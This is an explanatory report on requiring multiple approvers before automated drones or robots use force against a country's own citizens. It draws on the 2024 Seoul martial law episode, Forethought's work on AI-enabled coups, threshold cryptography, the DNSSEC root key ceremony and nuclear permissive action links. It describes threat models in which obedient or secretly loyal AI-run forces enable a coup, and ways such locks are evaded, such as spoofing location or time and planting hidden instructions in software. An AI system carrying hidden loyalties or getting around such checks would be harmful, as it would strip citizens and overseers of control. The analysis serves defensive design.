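# Multi-party authorization for using automated forces against citizens

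## Why add approvers back to an automated chain of command

Multi-party authorization is a rule under which an order takes effect only when several separate people or bodies have approved it. Nuclear forces use such rules, as do many banks when they move large sums. Since 2025 a few researchers have argued for applying the idea to automated force, meaning armed or coercive machines (drones, ground robots and the software that directs them) that can act with few or no human operators. They are concerned about its use against a country's own citizens. A ruler who wants to clear a square, arrest opponents or shut a parliament has always needed many people to carry out the order, and machines could make most of them unnecessary. Multi-party authorization would bring some people back into the process by requiring their approval. For automated force it is still almost entirely a proposal, so most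 of the evidence comes from analogies and from cases in which human soldiers received the order.

### The people between an order and a crowd

An order to use force against citizens starts with a head of state or a minister and passes through a senior commander, a unit commander and junior officers to the soldiers or police who face the crowd. Outside that chain of command, staff officers write up the order, lawyers review it, air controllers clear the helicopters and drivers transport the troops. Nobody designed these roles as a safeguard, and no constitution requires these people's consent, but any of them can refuse, delay or tell someone outside.

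Open refusal can end a career or bring a court martial. Delay carries little risk, because a slow officer can always claim he was waiting for confirmation. Leaking tends to come afterwards and restrains people mainly by making them think about a future trial. South Korea's six hours of martial law in December 2024 involved some refusal, some delay and some leaking, though in different proportions from the usual account.

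### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:23 p.m., according to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*. Soldiers and police moved to seal off the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled and which could vote martial law down. The force had about 1,500 troops, 107 vehicles and 12 Black Hawks, according to Defense Ministry data in *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. Lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. At about 1:02 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law in 2024* (2026). The soldiers had therefore had about two hours and forty minutes to stop the vote. Yoon lifted the decree at a Cabinet meeting at 4:30 a.m.

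*Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reports that the trial court found Yoon had told commanders to break down the Assembly's doors, by gunfire if necessary, drag out the people inside, and carry on even if the resolution passed. The officer in charge of the 707th Special Mission Group told The Korea Times (2024) that Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, had asked him whether he could keep out 150 lawmakers, half the chamber.

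OhmyNews' *낱낱이 살펴본 조성현 대령의 그날 행적... 참군인 아닌 내란가담자?* reconstructs one branch of the chain almost minute by minute from the court's findings. The defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, ordered Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, to send troops. Lee passed the order to Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led the command's 1st Security Group, and Cho passed it to his battalion commanders. The first men left at 11:10 p.m. Between 12:32 and 12:36 a.m. Yoon called Lee three times, asked why the troops were still not inside, and told him to have four soldiers carry out each lawmaker. At 12:42 Lee told Cho to go in and pull the lawmakers out. A minute later Cho called back and said that this was not a job for his unit, certainly not alone, and that Lee should talk to the Special Warfare commander. At 12:56 Lee told Cho to help from outside instead while special forces brought the lawmakers out. Cho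 did pass that order on, and six minutes later the vote was over.

The helicopters were delayed too. Radio logs in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *국회에 특전사 실어나른 조종사 “한 번 더 간다…연료 얼마 남았나”* show that the Capital Defense Command held the first flight outside Seoul's airspace from 10:59 to 11:11. After dropping their troops, some crews flew back to base for a second load, but the soldiers there were slow to board, and one crewman reported that they were not even approaching the aircraft. The second wave landed at the Assembly at 1:14, about twelve minutes after the vote, and left some three minutes later without unloading. If the first hold delayed the second trip by the same twelve minutes, then without it the second wave would have landed as the members were voting. Nobody can know whether the delay carried through, but the timing suggests that even a few minutes mattered.

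Inside the Assembly building, a security officer, Park You-soo, wrestled two soldiers to the floor. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), he said they were highly trained and clearly holding back, though this is one man's impression from a struggle. Meanwhile, according to prosecutors cited in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내란 가담 의혹’ 김명수 향하는 부하들 진술*, senior staff officers at the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly urged their chairman, Kim Myung-soo, to have the operation stopped, but he did nothing. Kim says he does not remember the advice.

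The leak came last, from Lee's aide and his driver, who had been in the car while President Yoon shouted over the phone. Both kept quiet at first out of fear, but later testified, and the court relied heavily on the aide's account. OhmyNews' *젊은 군인의 양심, 3성 장군의 몰락* quotes the judgment on one of those calls, in which Yoon complained that he had wanted the troops moving before the declaration, that everyone had opposed it, and that this was why things had gone wrong.

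Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, says in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) that various commanders refused orders and that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That is about half right, because the most senior commanders sent their troops. A Seoul court gave five of them between nine and eighteen years in prison, as The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports. In August 2026 a second special counsel indicted even Cho, whom the government decorated, overturning the first counsel's decision to clear him, according to Seoul Shinmun's *종합특검, “서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현 대령 ‘내란 가담혐의’ 기소* (2026). At 1:04, after the vote, Cho had directed a follow-up unit towards the Assembly and described its mission as pulling everyone out. At 1:20 he turned it back.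 The first counsel treats this as a refusal that helped to end the affair, while the second treats it as a retreat from an operation that had already failed.

Silent disapproval was common and achieved little. According to 백 (2026), in *국방부, ‘특전사 2인자’ 박정환 전 참모장 정직 3개월*, the Defense Ministry counted about 180 people who were directly or indirectly involved in the operation. Officers around Kwak's chief of staff sighed and held their heads. A disciplinary panel later suspended the chief of staff for three months because he kept working after he understood that the aim was unlawful.

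The formal consultation also did badly. Prosecutors charged the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, with failing to make the Cabinet deliberate properly before the declaration. The Supreme Court accepted that Yoon dominated the situation and that real deliberation would hardly have stopped him, according to the Yonhap report *계엄 못 막았나 안 막았나…'내란 부작위' 법원 판단 보니* (이, 2026). Several trials continue, and final rulings are unlikely before the second half of 2027. The Cabinet could advise Yoon, but it had no veto that soldiers would have recognised. The Assembly had a binding vote, and it was probably able to use it because staff and citizens stood in the way and because soldiers and officers were slow. Most of the people who stalled were not those whom the designer of an approval rule would have picked as approvers.

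### What machines take away

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the general argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup today needs soldiers who will cooperate. Mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines that carry out one person's orders replaced the soldiers, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone. The whole army would not have to be automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

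Automated forces can make a coup possible even if nobody intends one when the machines are bought. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival procures robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for them to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict.

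Forethought acknowledges limits to the argument. It concerns AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, good enough to replace soldiers altogether. Until then, a drone fleet still needs people to arm, repair and launch it, so the chain of people gets shorter long before it disappears. An overly obedient command structure is also only one of the paper's four military routes to a coup. The others are loyalties that a developer hides in the software, hacking, and the secret manufacture of a private force. An approval rule does much less against these because the attacker tries to bypass the official chain of command.

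If machines had carried out the orders in Seoul that night, there would have been no call from Cho back to his general and no slow boarding. There would also have been no restraint at the window unless somebody had programmed an equivalent. The helicopters might still have been held if a separate command controlled the airspace. A log would have replaced the accounts of the aide and the driver, and it could have provided better evidence than a frightened captain. Forethought notes that AI systems leave records which other systems can check. But a log would restrain people only if someone outside the chain of command could read it.

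One answer is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law but acknowledges that this is hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, rival authorities disagree about what the law is, and armies may not trust a machine to decide. Multi-party authorization requires less of the machine, which only has to check whether enough of the right people have approved an order, not whether a decree of martial law is valid. People still make that judgment, and they may behave as Yoon's Cabinet did.

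The 2026 post calls for rules that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. It lists multi-party authorization, a limit on the amount of autonomous force that any one human can command, and geofencing, which is software that keeps a machine from operating outside (or inside) a marked area. It leaves the design of these measures to others. The 2025 paper is slightly more specific, proposing that orders pass through several officials or need the approval of several, possibly with a judicial veto. The measures depend on one another. For example, a geofence around a country's own cities gives little protection if the commander can change its boundaries alone, so someone else has to approve the changes.

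### A rogue officer and a rogue ruler

Many weapon locks exist to stop a subordinate, such as a mutinous colonel or a panicked operator, from acting without the leader. A permissive action link, the coded lock in a nuclear weapon, prevents arming without a code from higher command. A two-person rule adds a check at the bottom of the chain of command by requiring two qualified people to be present and agree before a sensitive act. Leaders have good reason to pay for such locks because they make the leader's own permission indispensable.

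None of this restrains the leader. In Seoul, the problem was that permission came from above. Even a perfect code lock on the Special Warfare Command's weapons would have opened at once, because Yoon's side would have sent the code. A lock against a leader who turns on the public needs different key-holders. Key-holders are the people or bodies whose approval, often given with a cryptographic key, counts towards the required total, and at least some of them must be people the leader cannot appoint, dismiss or frighten. The leader must also not have sole control over the root of trust, the key or component that determines which approvals and software updates a machine accepts, because he could use it to enrol new key-holders.

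The two aims can conflict. If any three of five key-holders can activate a fleet, three of them could do so behind the president's back, which is the danger a code lock exists to prevent. It is safer to require outside approvals in addition to the lawful commander's order, so that the machines move only if the commander orders it and enough others agree. The outside approvers can then block the use of force but can't start it themselves. However, they could also block a justified order, such as one given during an armed attack on the parliament. An emergency bypass would address this by letting a commander use force first and report or seek approval later, but a commander could misuse it by claiming an emergency, as Yoon did when he called his decree an emergency measure.

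### Where approval can come in

Using an automated system against a crowd involves four separate decisions: buying the system, deploying it domestically, activating it, and using force on each occasion. A rule can require several approvals for any of these decisions, and the choice of which one matters a great deal.

A legislature approves the purchase of automated forces when it funds them, often years ahead and partly in public. It can reject a type of machine outright or insist that the maker build in locks, but it cannot know who will be in charge when the machines arrive.

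Deployment at home means moving machines from a depot or a border into a city, or lifting a geofence. The twelve-minute hold over Seoul was a crude check on deployment, because one command decided when another's aircraft could enter the capital. Requests to deploy should be rare enough for approvers to take each one seriously. The check is weakest against a force that is already in the capital for legitimate reasons, as Lee's was.

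Multi-key activation can make the check physical, using a technical lock that keeps machines inactive until enough key-holders approve. The number required is the quorum, usually written m-of-n, meaning m approvals from a group of n. The lock works on the time scale of a coup, which is hours. It also covers machines that somebody bought and stationed lawfully but now wants to misuse.

Approving each use of force puts the decision closest to the harm, but this is impossible by definition for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines them as systems that, once a user has activated them, find a target and fire without a person's approval. The last human decision is therefore whether to activate the weapon. An authorization token falls between approving every shot and approving only activation. It is a signed digital order that states which machines may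 use force, what force they may use, where, and until when, so the approvers agree to a bounded amount of force without seeing each target.

### The position at the end of 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and legal review. It also requires a form of multi-party approval. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. Some categories are exempt from this review,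 including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming fire, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

The directive acts at the first of the four decisions and stops short of the last. It does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each shot, or require a second person's consent when a commander activates a system. It has no special procedure for use against citizens, and it binds the Defense Department but not the police. The review may well catch a bad weapon, but it gives little protection against a president who would misuse one, because the president appoints and can remove all the officials who sit on it. The directive is also easy to undo. Forethought notes that no other rule governs autonomous weapons and that the government could rescind this one at any point. An order to rewrite the directive has already been issued,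 while bills from 2026 would put some limits into statute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the premise that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The organisation around these weapons is changing faster than the rules. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military, as The Straits Times reports in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander, and the command until 1 October 2027 to reach initial operational capability.

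Neither report describes a domestic role for the command. It matters because it gathers scattered drone programs under one headquarters, and because a new combatant command needs a statute, so Congress could ask for approval rules in return for passing one. Congress may have less leverage than this suggests, since according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

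It is unclear whether any state already requires several parties to approve the domestic use of automated force. Forethought's post presents multi-party authorization as work still to be done and names no country that has it. This is weak evidence that none does, because the post is mostly about the United States and governments often keep the rules for police and interior troops secret.

At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, by Human Rights Watch's count. The version Human Rights Watch favours would cover policing as well as war. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would solve most of the problem wherever governments obeyed it. It would require meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons, which concerns what the human understands and can stop. This requirement doesn't specify how many humans must be involved, so one minister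 at a console could satisfy it.

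## How multi-key activation of a machine force would work

If machines stay locked until several key-holders approve, a single minister could not start them. Engineers could build such a lock from shared keys, signed orders and permissions that expire, which banks and the operators of the internet's address system already use. Applying these methods to weapons used at home is still a proposal.

### One order, from request to expiry

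Suppose a president wants to send forty armed drones to a protest outside the parliament. The fleet has five key-holders: the speaker of the parliament, the leader of the largest opposition party, a senior judge, the ombudsman and the chief of the armed forces. The drones stay locked unless three of the key-holders approve and the lawful commander also signs.

The president's staff first fill in a request. It has to be precise because the drones will later compare their own situation with it. It lists the serial numbers of the forty drones, the coordinates of the area's boundary, the start and end times, and the kind of force allowed, which might be cameras and loudspeakers only, tear gas, or live fire. The request also has a number that may not be reused, and it includes the reasons and evidence, which only humans will read.

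Each key-holder receives the request on a separate device that stores that person's secret. Software on the device condenses the text into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The key-holder approves the request by signing the hash, so nobody can get approval for cameras and then change the text to live fire. The weak point is the screen, since a tampered device could display one request and sign another. The devices should therefore come from somebody other than the president's office, and key-holders should be able to compare hashes over the phone.

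A key-holder can sign, ask questions, take advice or do nothing, and doing nothing counts as a refusal. When the third approval arrives, a server combines the approvals with the commander's order and produces an authorization token. The server needs little trust because it cannot create an approval, although whoever runs it could delay or lose one.

Each drone then runs its own checks before unlocking its weapon. It tests the signature against a public key stored on board, which can confirm signatures but can't create them. It looks for its own serial number in the list, compares its position with the boundary and its clock with the start and end times, and confirms that it hasn't already used a token with the same token number. If any check fails, the weapon stays locked. The drone has to repeat the time and place checks throughout the flight, or it could unlock its weapon inside the boundary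 and then leave with it still unlocked.

The time and location checks are easier to fool than the signature. Setting a drone's clock back can make a token last longer, and a false satellite signal can make the drone miscalculate its location. Designers can make both attacks harder. For example, an onboard timer that starts when the token arrives and only counts down makes it harder to extend the token.

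The weapon locks again at the end time. The drone should still be able to fly home, because it would endanger the crowd below if it fell when its permission lapsed. If the president wants to continue, his staff must submit a new request.

### Permission that expires, compared with an off-switch

The same five people could instead hold an off-switch. The drones would work from the day the government bought them, and any three key-holders could shut them down. If nobody acted, the drones would keep working, whereas with multi-key activation they would stay off.

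If the drones run until key-holders use an off-switch, the president can keep them running by cutting the phone lines, jamming the radio link or locking three of the five key-holders in a room, since the remaining two are too few to use the switch. If the drones instead need permission that expires, the same tactics leave them locked when the current token runs out. To keep them operating, the president has to get signatures from three people who may not want to give them, which is harder than stopping three people from using their keys.

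The drawback is that the machines can also lock when the country needs them. If a foreign attack killed the key-holders or cut their communications, each drone would lock when its token expired. A state that fears a surprise attack will want to keep its air defences outside the scheme or give them tokens that last longer.

How long a token lasts is a compromise. If the key-holders change their minds, the ruler can still use whatever time is left. In Seoul, a 24-hour token issued on the morning of 3 December for a patrol of the capital could have covered the whole attempt to stop the vote. One-hour tokens would have limited the damage, but they would also require 24 requests a day for every continuous operation, and people who receive that many may start approving them without reading. One reasonable arrangement is to issue long tokens for machines on a remote border and very short ones for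 machines in a city.

An off-switch is still a useful addition because it can end a token early when the link works, but it should not be the only control.

### Splitting one key among several people

The drones accept a signature made with a secret key, so an official who holds that key can act alone. Giving copies to five officials would let any one of them do the same.

Physical locks could solve the problem, but only clumsily. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. The smallest solution needs 462 locks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

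Shamir's solution uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each key-holder receives its height at a different value of x. Any two key-holders can reconstruct the line and read off the secret. A single key-holder has only one point, which is not enough to determine the line because lines of any slope can pass through it.

A small example with three key-holders, any two of whom can recover the secret, shows how this works. The secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4, which gives f(x) = 7 + 4x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after division by 11 counts, as hours wrap round on a clock. The shares are:

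- f(1) = 11, which becomes 0
- f(2) = 15, which becomes 4
- f(3) = 19, which becomes 8

The first two key-holders find that the line rises from 0 to 4 in one step. They go back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third also find a rise of 4 per step, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 4 − 8 = −4, again 7. The first and third find a rise of 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so they also subtract 4 from 0 and get 7.

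The second key-holder alone knows only that f(2) = 4. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 2, and if it were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share gives no information about the secret, even to someone with an infinitely fast computer. Real systems use enormous prime numbers in place of 11 so that nobody can guess the key.

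A quorum of three needs a parabola, which has one more term than a line, and each additional member adds another term. Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1 shares for a quorum of k, as in 3-of-5. The group can then lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief with two shares learns nothing about it. A group can also replace all its shares without changing the key by drawing a new curve through the same secret. A thief then can't combine old shares with new ones.

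Secret sharing can also hide the fact that one person can act alone. Shamir describes a company that requires three shares to sign a check and gives its president three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. A government could likewise give one official three shares of the key that activates its drones and still accurately describe the system as requiring three shares.

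### Signing without assembling the key

Secret sharing protects a key while nobody is using it. In Shamir's example, company executives insert their cards into a signing device, which rebuilds a temporary copy of the whole key, signs the check and destroys the copy. He points out that the device stores no secrets and so needs no protection against inspection. However, someone could modify the device beforehand to keep the copy. A ruler who did this would need the key-holders' cooperation only once, and could then sign any order himself.

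Threshold signatures remove that moment of danger. The key-holders compute a signature together "without combining the private/secret key in any single place" (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). In the earlier example, the second and third key-holders would recover the secret by taking three times the share 4 and subtracting twice the share 8, which gives −4, or 7 modulo 11. The key is therefore a weighted sum of the shares. In a common type of signature named after Claus Schnorr, the signer multiplies the key by a number derived from the message and adds a random number. Because the key is a weighted sum, each key-holder can do this with one share, and somebody else can add up the results.

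Suppose the number derived from the drone order is 3. The second key-holder computes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, which is 3 modulo 11, adds a private random number, 5, and sends 8. The third computes 3 × (−2) × 8 = −48, which is 7 modulo 11, adds 9 and sends 5. The two results add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11. One person with the whole key, 7, and the combined random number, 14, would have computed 14 + 3 × 7 = 35, which is also 2. The random numbers hid both key-holders' shares, and no device reconstructed the whole key. A real protocol needs further protections against dishonest participants.

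One such protocol is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies it in enough detail for programmers to build. The US standards agency NIST is still gathering candidates. It has asked for threshold schemes whose output can replace that of an ordinary algorithm, so a drone could check the result exactly as it checks any other signature. NIST's project page lists 24 preview talks for late September and October 2026, so the process is still well short of a standard.

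The key must also be generated safely. If an official generates it on a laptop and then divides it into shares, that official has seen the whole key. With the threshold approach, the key-holders can avoid this by generating their shares jointly.

A simpler design replaces the common key with a separate key for each key-holder. The token carries three signatures, and the drone checks them against a list of five public keys. This also keeps any single device from holding enough to sign alone. The token records who approved, whereas a threshold signature normally looks the same whichever three people took part. That record would matter at a later trial over force used against citizens. The drawback is that every change of key-holder requires an update to the list on every drone, and whoever controls those updates could add names. Threshold signatures avoid these updates, but an investigator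 would need a separate log to find out who signed.

### A quorum that has worked since 2010

A quorum already controls one important cryptographic key, the internet's root key, although that key has nothing to do with force. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates website names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the computers that look up addresses, can detect forged answers. These signatures form a chain that begins with the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates that key through its affiliate PTI, and the company Verisign holds the next key down.

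Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), any use of the root key requires three of seven "crypto officers". They must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. The two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each have their own seven officers, according to slides by Filip, who has taken part in the ceremonies. The key is stored in tamper-resistant boxes that never connect to a network and can erase it if someone tries to open them.

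A key-holder describes the procedure in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The officers travel to the site, check seals and serial numbers, and use physical keys to open the boxes that hold their credentials. ICANN staff then carry out a script while the officers watch and a camera streams the event. The officers never touch the root key. They insert three smartcards, one at a time, and a quorum must stay in the room while the device is active. The published policy sets the PIN for every card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked boxes, the witnesses and the need for several people.

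In this design, which is older than threshold signing, the whole key sits inside one device and the quorum only unlocks it. Secret sharing protects the backups. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key, and all seven must prove every year that they still have their shares.

The root key is also an example of renewable permission. Each signature made with it may be valid for at most 21 days, and a typical ceremony produces enough signatures for three months. If the officers stopped coming, the signatures would run out and resolvers that check them would begin to reject answers. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 58 numbered ceremonies from June 2010 to July 2025, usually four a year.

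The pandemic strained this arrangement in 2020. On 7 April the operator revised its policy to allow extra signatures further in advance. A ceremony on 23 April produced nine months' worth, and the next one, in February 2021, did the same. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, report that people attended remotely in 2021 and that normal ceremonies did not resume until 2022. The operator stored the extra signatures and released them as they came due. The current policy requires the two operators and their executives to agree to any decision to sign that far ahead. It does not mention the outside officers, though they would still have to unlock the key.

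This was a sensible response to closed borders, and nobody has suggested that the operator abused it. But a ruler could use the same provision to collect months of permission during an emergency and then stop consulting the key-holders. Drones could prevent this by generating a new random number before each operation and accepting only a token that contained it. Nobody could sign in advance because nobody would know the number.

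Replacing the root key itself is slow. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that many resolvers accept a new key after seeing it signed by the old key for some time. The operator postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some resolvers did not seem ready. It generated the present key in April 2024 and brought it into use on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN said the change had gone to plan, though it was looking into reports of affected systems. A drone fleet has far fewer devices and one owner, so it could change keys faster. That would help after a theft, but it would also help a ruler who controls the root of trust install his own key.

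The comparison with armed drones has limits. The operator must be able to arrange a ceremony with 30 days' notice, and a broken safe lock once delayed one by two days, while the events in Seoul took six hours. The officers confirm that the staff followed the procedure. They rarely have to decide whether a signature is a good idea, and no president is pressing them for a result. Both sites are in the United States, and the APNIC account warns that the US government could keep the officers out. A government could also block drone key-holders if they all lived in the capital.

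### What the odds look like

How large should the quorum be? If each of n key-holders approves independently with probability p, the probability of getting at least m approvals is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for k = m, m + 1, …, n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For 3-of-5, the formula adds the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals.

In this example, a key-holder approves a justified order with probability 0.95 and an abusive one with probability 0.20. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for orders of this kind. The remaining 0.05 for justified orders has to cover key-holders who are asleep or out of reach as well as those who disagree. The last column of the table adds a 30 per cent chance, also illustrative, that the ruler controls every key-holder and can get any order approved.

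| Rule | Justified order approved | Abusive order approved | Abusive order approved, with a 30% chance of total control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.999 | 0.058 | 0.34 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.305 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.77 | 0.0003 | 0.300 |

If the key-holders are independent, a 3-of-5 rule allows more justified orders than a single key does, because two people can be missing, and it allows fewer abusive ones. Requiring all five keys nearly eliminates abuse but blocks almost a quarter of justified orders. With these numbers, 4-of-5 looks like a good choice.

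Most of that advantage disappears in the last column. For 3-of-5, the risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.058, or about 0.34. No threshold can lower it below 0.30, because a ruler who controls all five people can meet any threshold. The independence of the key-holders therefore matters more than the size of the quorum. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 lowers the risk by four percentage points, while keeping 3-of-5 and reducing the chance of total control from 30 to 5 per cent lowers it to about 0.105.

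Partial control is more likely in practice, and it also weakens the safeguard a lot. Suppose the president appoints the chief of the armed forces and leads the speaker's party, and both will sign anything. He then needs only one of the other three to sign. With the same odds, he gets that signature 49 per cent of the time, even though most of the key-holders are still honest. With only one loyal key-holder, he gets the three approvals he needs 18 per cent of the time.

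Threshold cryptography depends on the same condition. Connolly and colleagues state that its security generally assumes an attacker has corrupted fewer participants than the threshold. If a signature requires three shares, forging it with two is impractical, but an attacker who has all three can sign.

A ruler who is refused can ask again. If each abusive request had an independent 5.8 per cent chance of approval, at least one of ten requests would succeed about 45 per cent of the time. Real key-holders would remember their earlier refusals, so the true figure is probably lower, but the ruler's staff could reword a request or wait until three different people are on duty. A waiting period after a refusal would help, as would a rule that every key-holder sees all earlier requests.

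The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful even when nobody is corrupt. Key-holders who read the same newspapers, fear the same unrest or rely on the same intelligence briefing will tend to make the same mistakes. Shamir thought his method ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which is a good description of the people to choose as key-holders. He also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group. Under an m-of-n rule, blocking an order takes n − m + 1 people, which is one person under 5-of-5 and three under 3-of-5.

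### What a valid token cannot establish

A valid token shows that someone used enough of the right keys to approve an exact text, but not that the text is true. The request for forty drones may be based on a claim that gunmen are in the crowd, and the key-holders may have only the president's word and a video that his staff selected. A single false report could then produce all five signatures. Key-holders need their own sources, such as someone at the square or direct access to the drones' cameras. Even then, they may have only minutes to decide, at night, while officials tell them that people are dying.

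A judge's signature looks the same whether she signed freely or at gunpoint. Some security systems provide a second PIN for use under duress, which appears to work but secretly produces an invalid approval. This may gain a few minutes, but a ruler who sees that the drones remain locked will know that somebody cheated, and some threshold protocols make it possible to identify whose contribution was invalid. Placing key-holders in different cities, or even abroad, makes it harder to seize enough of them at once, but it does not protect their families, and officials abroad may be hard to reach in a real emergency.

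The token also can't physically stop the drone, so software or a circuit on board has to read it and keep the weapon locked when a check fails. If a technician can bypass that circuit, or a hidden instruction makes the software obey the president regardless, the token makes no difference. One way to look for tampering is to record a digital fingerprint of the software and check the software against it at regular intervals. Forethought recommends this for AI models, with copies of the fingerprint kept in several safe places. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the software since the fingerprint was recorded, but not whether the developers had already put in a hidden instruction.

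## Permissive action links and the two-person rule in nuclear forces

The permissive action link, or PAL, has locked some American nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. It is the closest working equivalent of the lock proposed for armed drones. American officials wanted it to stop allied pilots, thieves and their own officers from using the weapons without authorization. Although a president supported it, the military took decades to adopt it fully.

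### A sentry beside a loaded aircraft

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe but lacked the political support to station enough troops there to stop one. Bellovin (2004) writes in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that the country relied on nuclear weapons instead and placed some with allied forces. American law allowed only the president to authorise use of the weapons.

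In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as their scientific adviser. On one runway they found an allied aircraft ready to take off at the first warning, with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

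Agnew had recently seen a device that could do better. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces it to engineers working on accident prevention at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. They already had sensors that kept a warhead's arming circuit open until they detected the conditions of a real flight, but these sensors could not work in a demolition charge, which never flies. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch inside the casing that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. The signal was unusual, but nobody had yet thought of keeping it secret. Agnew realised that if only Americans knew it, a foreign pilot could steal the bomb but not explode it.

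Military leaders resented the suggestion that weapons needed to be locked against them, and they feared that a lock would jam. Some of the official studies of 1961 recommended relying on guards instead of hardware. Stevens records that the services also objected to the original name, "prescribed action link", and insisted on "permissive".

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160) of 6 June 1962 committed the government to fit locks to every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which also covered American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters. It cost about $23 million, and Wiesner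 expected the work to finish in August 1964.

Wiesner's memo lists four things such a lock might achieve, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping one deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

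He thought the equipment then available would probably achieve the first and would deter the third. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The list does not include an unlawful order from the president.

### From combination locks to twelve digits

The locks came in several generations. The table combines declassified descriptions with what independent researchers have pieced together. Category C is the least certain entry, since many accounts omit it and it may have been a late version of Category B.

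| Type | Code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Covered a socket or blocked access to the arming controls |
| Category A | 4 digits | Switch inside a missile warhead, opened with a portable box and a cable |
| Category B | 4 digits | Similar switch for bombs, which a crew could operate from the cockpit |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locked up after too many wrong codes |
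| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, so one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes served for training or disabled the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disabled the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

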